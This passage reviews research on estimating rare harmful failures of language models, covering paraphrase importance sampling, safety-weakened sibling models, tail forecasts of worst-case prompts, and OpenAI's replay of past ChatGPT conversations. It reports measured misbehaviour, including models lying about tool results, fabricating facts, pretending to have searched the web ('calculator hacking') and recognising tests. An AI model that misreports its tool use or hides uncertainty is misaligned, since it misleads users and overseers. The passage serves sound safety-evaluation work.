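These are the most extreme of 25 paraphrases, and the highest of many uncertain estimates tends to be too high. Angell and colleagues therefore checked them with new direct samples. For each of 100 requests, they drew 100 rollouts from each model with the original wording and 100 with the paraphrase that had the highest estimate. The share of requests with at least one harmful reply rose from 11% to 61% for Llama-3.1-8B, from 5% to 31% for Phi-4 and from 17% to 64% for Qwen2.5-7B. This confirms that the paraphrases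 are riskier, but a hundred rollouts are too few to confirm the tiny rates estimated for the original wordings.

Some paraphrases also changed the meaning. In one original request, the user wants to dispute a credit card charge because it is the only way to "trick" a shop into giving a refund. The paraphrase leaves out the trick and asks for help to "proceed legally". Part of the increase in harmful replies may therefore come from paraphrases that made the request itself more innocent, not just its wording.

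### Averaging over prompts

The failure rate across a whole service is an average over the prompts that people send:

overall rate = Σ D(x) p(x),

where D(x) is the share of prompts that are x and p(x) is the failure rate at that prompt.

Suppose 0.1% of prompts have a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 and the rest almost never cause a failure. The overall rate is 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million. A tester who picks 100 prompts at random has a 90% chance of picking none of the risky ones, since 0.999¹⁰⁰ is about 0.90. The tester would then conclude that the model almost never fails, even with a perfect estimate for each prompt. The tester would need about 3,000 prompts for a 95% chance of including a risky one.

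The tester should therefore spread the rollouts over as many prompts as possible. Suppose a less safety-trained sibling fails half of the time at the risky prompts, always with the same weight, and its failures elsewhere have negligible weights. The tester can afford 1.5 million rollouts:

| How the tester uses 1.5 million rollouts | Expected risky prompts | Relative error |
|---|---|---|
| Direct sampling, one rollout for each of 1.5 million prompts | 1,500, with 1.5 failures | 82% |
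| Sibling, 500 rollouts for each of 3,000 prompts | 3 | 58% |
| Sibling, one rollout for each of 1.5 million prompts | 1,500, with 750 failures | 4% |

With 500 rollouts per prompt, the tester gets an accurate failure rate for three risky prompts but only a rough idea of how common such prompts are. One rollout per prompt gives an accurate average failure rate across prompts, though not a useful estimate for any single prompt. Angell and colleagues' method suits the one-rollout design because it uses the same steering settings for every prompt.

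A tester can also choose risky prompts more often and correct for it. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* applies this idea to benchmarks that models almost always pass. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) reports that the remaining failures concentrate in certain kinds of question, and uses the cross-entropy method to find these and sample them more often. Mixing in questions from the original distribution keeps the weights bounded. Someone who changes both the prompts and the model has to multiply two weights:

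[D(x)/R(x)] × [P(y | x)/Q(y | x)],

where R(x) is the share of prompt x in the test, and P and Q are the deployed model's and the sibling's probabilities of the output.

### Rare failures over a distribution of prompts

Wu and Hilton began this line of work on language models in 2024 at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), using models with one, two or four layers. ARC's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* summarises the results. The models wrote a single token by greedy decoding, so each prompt either always produced the target token or never did. The only unknown was the share of prompts that produced it.

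The true shares lay between 1 in a billion and 1 in 100,000 for 256 target tokens in each of eight prompt distributions. Each method was limited to about 65,000 model runs, too few for direct sampling to find most of these events. Importance sampling over prompts gave better estimates than fitting a distribution to the model's internal activations and extending its tail. But the prompts were strings of independently chosen tokens, unlike anything a person would type, and ARC notes that a filter could easily block a single unwanted token.

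An estimate like this depends on the choice of prompts. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) generated random prompts from the vocabulary of a separate model, then estimated how often these prompts cause extremely long or repetitive replies. Their method needs only a model's replies, so they could also apply it to GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The estimates varied substantially between models, and for the same model when the prompts came from a different vocabulary. They say their figures are reference measures for comparing models, not estimates of what happens in deployment.

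### Predicting the worst prompt

Some failures are so serious that a developer cares less about the average than about whether any prompt will cause them reliably. If F(τ) is the share of prompts with a failure rate of at most τ, the probability that at least one of n new prompts has a higher rate is

1 − F(τ)ⁿ.

If 0.1% of prompts exceed τ, for example, the probability that at least one of 1,000 new prompts does so is 63%.

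Angell and colleagues tested this formula on their 7,725 paraphrases. They randomly assigned 30% to an evaluation set, estimated F from it, and predicted the worst failure rate among prompts from the other 70%. The predictions were accurate at several thresholds. But because there were 25 paraphrases of each request, the evaluation set almost certainly included at least one version of every request. The test therefore shows that the method can predict the risk of new wordings of requests already sampled, but gives little evidence about new requests.

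The formula also can't predict a failure rate higher than any in the evaluation set. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extend the highest measured rates to larger numbers of prompts. They convert each failure rate p into a score,

ψ = −log(−log p),

which rises as p rises. For many distributions, the logarithm of the share of prompts above a given score is close to a straight line at high scores:

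log(share of prompts with a score above ψ) = aψ + b.

Jones and colleagues fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the evaluation set. Setting the share to 1/n then gives the score that about one in n prompts will exceed, and converting this score back gives a failure rate.

Suppose that 1 in 100 prompts has a failure rate above 1 in 10^6, and 1 in 1,000 has a rate above 1 in 10^4. The exponent shrinks by a third, from 6 to 4, when the number of prompts grows tenfold. If this trend continues with each further tenfold increase, the highest failure rate will be about 1 in 460 among 10,000 prompts and about 1 in 60 among 100,000. A developer could predict a serious problem from an evaluation in which no prompt failed more than once in 10,000 rollouts.

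For the main test, a helpful-only version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances. This less safety-trained model supplied the prompts, not the failures. Jones and colleagues used 100 to 1,000 of these prompts to predict the highest failure rate among 10,000 to 90,000 others. Their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual rate 72% of the time, and 86% when they used 900 prompts to predict the result for 90,000. The forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

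Most of these tests counted only one fixed sentence of harmful instructions as a failure, because a single run of the model gives that sentence's probability, but a model can express the same instructions in many other ways. In a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers drew 100 or 500 rollouts for each of 10,000 prompts and counted replies that contained a key word. In three out of four cases, they correctly predicted whether the highest failure rate would exceed 50%. They also suggested importance sampling as a way to measure each prompt's rate with less compute, which Angell and colleagues' method now makes possible for models whose weights are available.

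Jones and colleagues never extended their forecasts beyond three orders of magnitude. Predicting the worst of a billion prompts from a test of 1,000 would require extending them by six. They also drew their test prompts from the same source as the prompts they made forecasts about, whereas people may change what they ask once a more capable model is available.

### Replaying past conversations

A developer can get a more realistic mix of prompts from its own users. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe how OpenAI does this with a method called Deployment Simulation:

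1. A program takes a random sample of recent ChatGPT conversations with the current model and removes identifying information.
2. It cuts each conversation off after one of the user's messages.
3. The new model, which OpenAI has not yet released, writes the next reply.
4. A judge model labels the reply for each kind of misbehaviour, and the share of flagged replies is the forecast.
5. After release, the same judge labels real conversations with the new model, and the researchers compare the two rates.

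The method samples from the model that OpenAI plans to deploy rather than from a sibling, using realistic prompts that include the earlier turns of each conversation.

Realistic prompts also reduce the chance that the model recognises a test. When OpenAI asked GPT-5.2 whether conversations came from real use or a test, the model classified 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests. For ordinary safety and capability tests, the figure was between 98.9% and 100%.

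The main experiment covered 20 kinds of misbehaviour by GPT-5.4 Thinking, from hateful content to lying about a tool's results. The researchers registered their predictions on 6 March 2026, before the model's release. They later made the simulation more realistic and registered revised predictions on 20 April, after the release but one day before anyone on the team looked at the results. The final comparison uses the revised predictions.

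### How accurate the forecasts were

The table gives six of the 20 results, in flagged replies per 100,000. A simple alternative to the simulation is to assume that GPT-5.4 will misbehave as often as GPT-5.2 did.

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
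| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 across several releases. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was 21 times too low and concerned calculator hacking, in which the model uses its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web.

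Williams and colleagues had predicted that the simulation would be more accurate than reusing GPT-5.2's rates. It was more accurate for 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was no better. Many rates barely changed between the two models, so the old rate was often already close. Of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation was closer in eight.

The simulation also predicted the direction of large changes better than OpenAI's Challenging Prompts, a set of real prompts that had caused misbehaviour before. Over three releases, there were 13 large changes in kinds of content that both methods covered. The simulation predicted the direction of 12, and Challenging Prompts predicted seven.

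To find the source of the errors, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations. The prompts were the same, so any difference from its real failure rates must come from the simulation or from chance. This difference accounted for most of the largest errors. With a perfect simulation, the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5. Changes in what users asked therefore mattered less than differences between the simulation and the real product.

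These comparisons don't test the judge, because the same model labelled both the simulated and the real replies. A consistent mistake would affect both rates and leave the forecast looking accurate. The results also exclude business accounts, programming tools and conversations with attached files. Even for one model in ChatGPT, flagged rates often varied more from week to week than between releases, partly because OpenAI changed the system prompt during that time. A single failure rate for a deployed model is therefore an average over a period in which the product changed.

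Agents are harder to simulate because their next step depends on files, websites and programs that may have changed. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues instead had a second model imitate the tools, using about 120,000 past sessions in which OpenAI employees worked with a coding agent. At first, a third model comparing real and simulated sessions picked the simulated one as real only 11.6% of the time. When the second model could also use the original session, the code, past tool results and read-only network services, the rate rose to 49.5%, about the same as guessing.

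### Public conversations instead of private ones

Outside researchers can replay conversations from WildChat in place of ChatGPT's private ones. WildChat is a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024, shared by users who agreed to this in exchange for free access to older OpenAI models. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) replayed about 100,000 of these conversations with five newer OpenAI models and compared the results with real use for 19 kinds of misbehaviour.

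They found that 95% of the predictions were within a factor of about 11 (1.04 orders of magnitude) of the real rate. For three of these models, Williams and colleagues report that the predictions were off by an average factor of 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with recent private conversations. Errors were about 37 times larger for six kinds of misbehaviour that mostly involve tools or long tasks than for the rest. Few people used chatbots in this way when WildChat was collecting conversations.

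OpenAI's judge could also read the models' private reasoning, which outsiders usually can't see. Without that reasoning, the average error for misaligned behaviour rose from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0. For replies that concealed the model's uncertainty, the error became about three times larger.

Both sets of rates describe the model together with OpenAI's other safeguards. A rate for the model alone would measure something different, as do tests that switch the classifiers off. Sheahan and Carroll could make this comparison because they work at OpenAI. An outsider can replay WildChat but can't check the result against real use.

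### Below one in 200,000

OpenAI says the simulation in these experiments can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. The search for new kinds of misbehaviour covered about 700,000 real conversations with GPT-5.4. Assuming that reviewers would notice anything that appeared at least ten times, the search could rule out only new behaviour more common than about 1 in 35,000.

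A less safety-trained sibling could extend the simulation to rarer failures. Suppose 1 in 10,000 conversations is risky, and the new model fails in 1 of 1,000 replies to those. The overall failure rate is 1 in 10 million, and replaying 200,000 conversations with the new model has only a 2% chance of producing a failure. Now let a sibling write the replies, and suppose it fails half of the time in the risky conversations. The sample contains about 20 risky conversations and 10 failures, each with a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002. The estimate is

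10 × 0.002/200,000 = 1 in 10 million,

with a relative error of about 32%.

A judge that wrongly flags 1 harmless reply in 10,000 would make this estimate about 1,000 times too high, because it would flag about 20 harmless replies with weights near 1. A person could reread the flagged replies with the largest weights and remove the harmless ones. The tester could also run each failure through the product's filters and count only those that get through, which would give the rate at which failures reach users.

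Other obstacles are more serious. The models in OpenAI's experiments reason at length before they reply, which makes the weights uneven, and the sibling would need good coverage in every kind of conversation, not just at one prompt. A sibling also makes failures more common only in the conversations that the tester replays. If a failure requires a situation that occurs in 1 of 10 million conversations, or a tool that didn't exist when the conversations took place, the sample probably won't include that situation or tool, and the sibling can't supply it.

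Williams and colleagues suggest that future research could make misbehaviour more likely in the sample and then correct for the change, and they cite Angell and colleagues' work as one possible approach. Angell and colleagues describe estimating how often failures occur "in-the-wild" as an extremely valuable next step.

None of these studies compares an estimate from a less safety-trained sibling with production data. Angell and colleagues, Yang and colleagues, Reichherzer and colleagues, and Pernice and Aranguri used samples from the model itself as their reference, at prompts they had chosen. Williams and colleagues had production data but no sibling. A developer with both could start with failures that occur at rates between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 200,000, because it would have enough real conversations to check the estimates.
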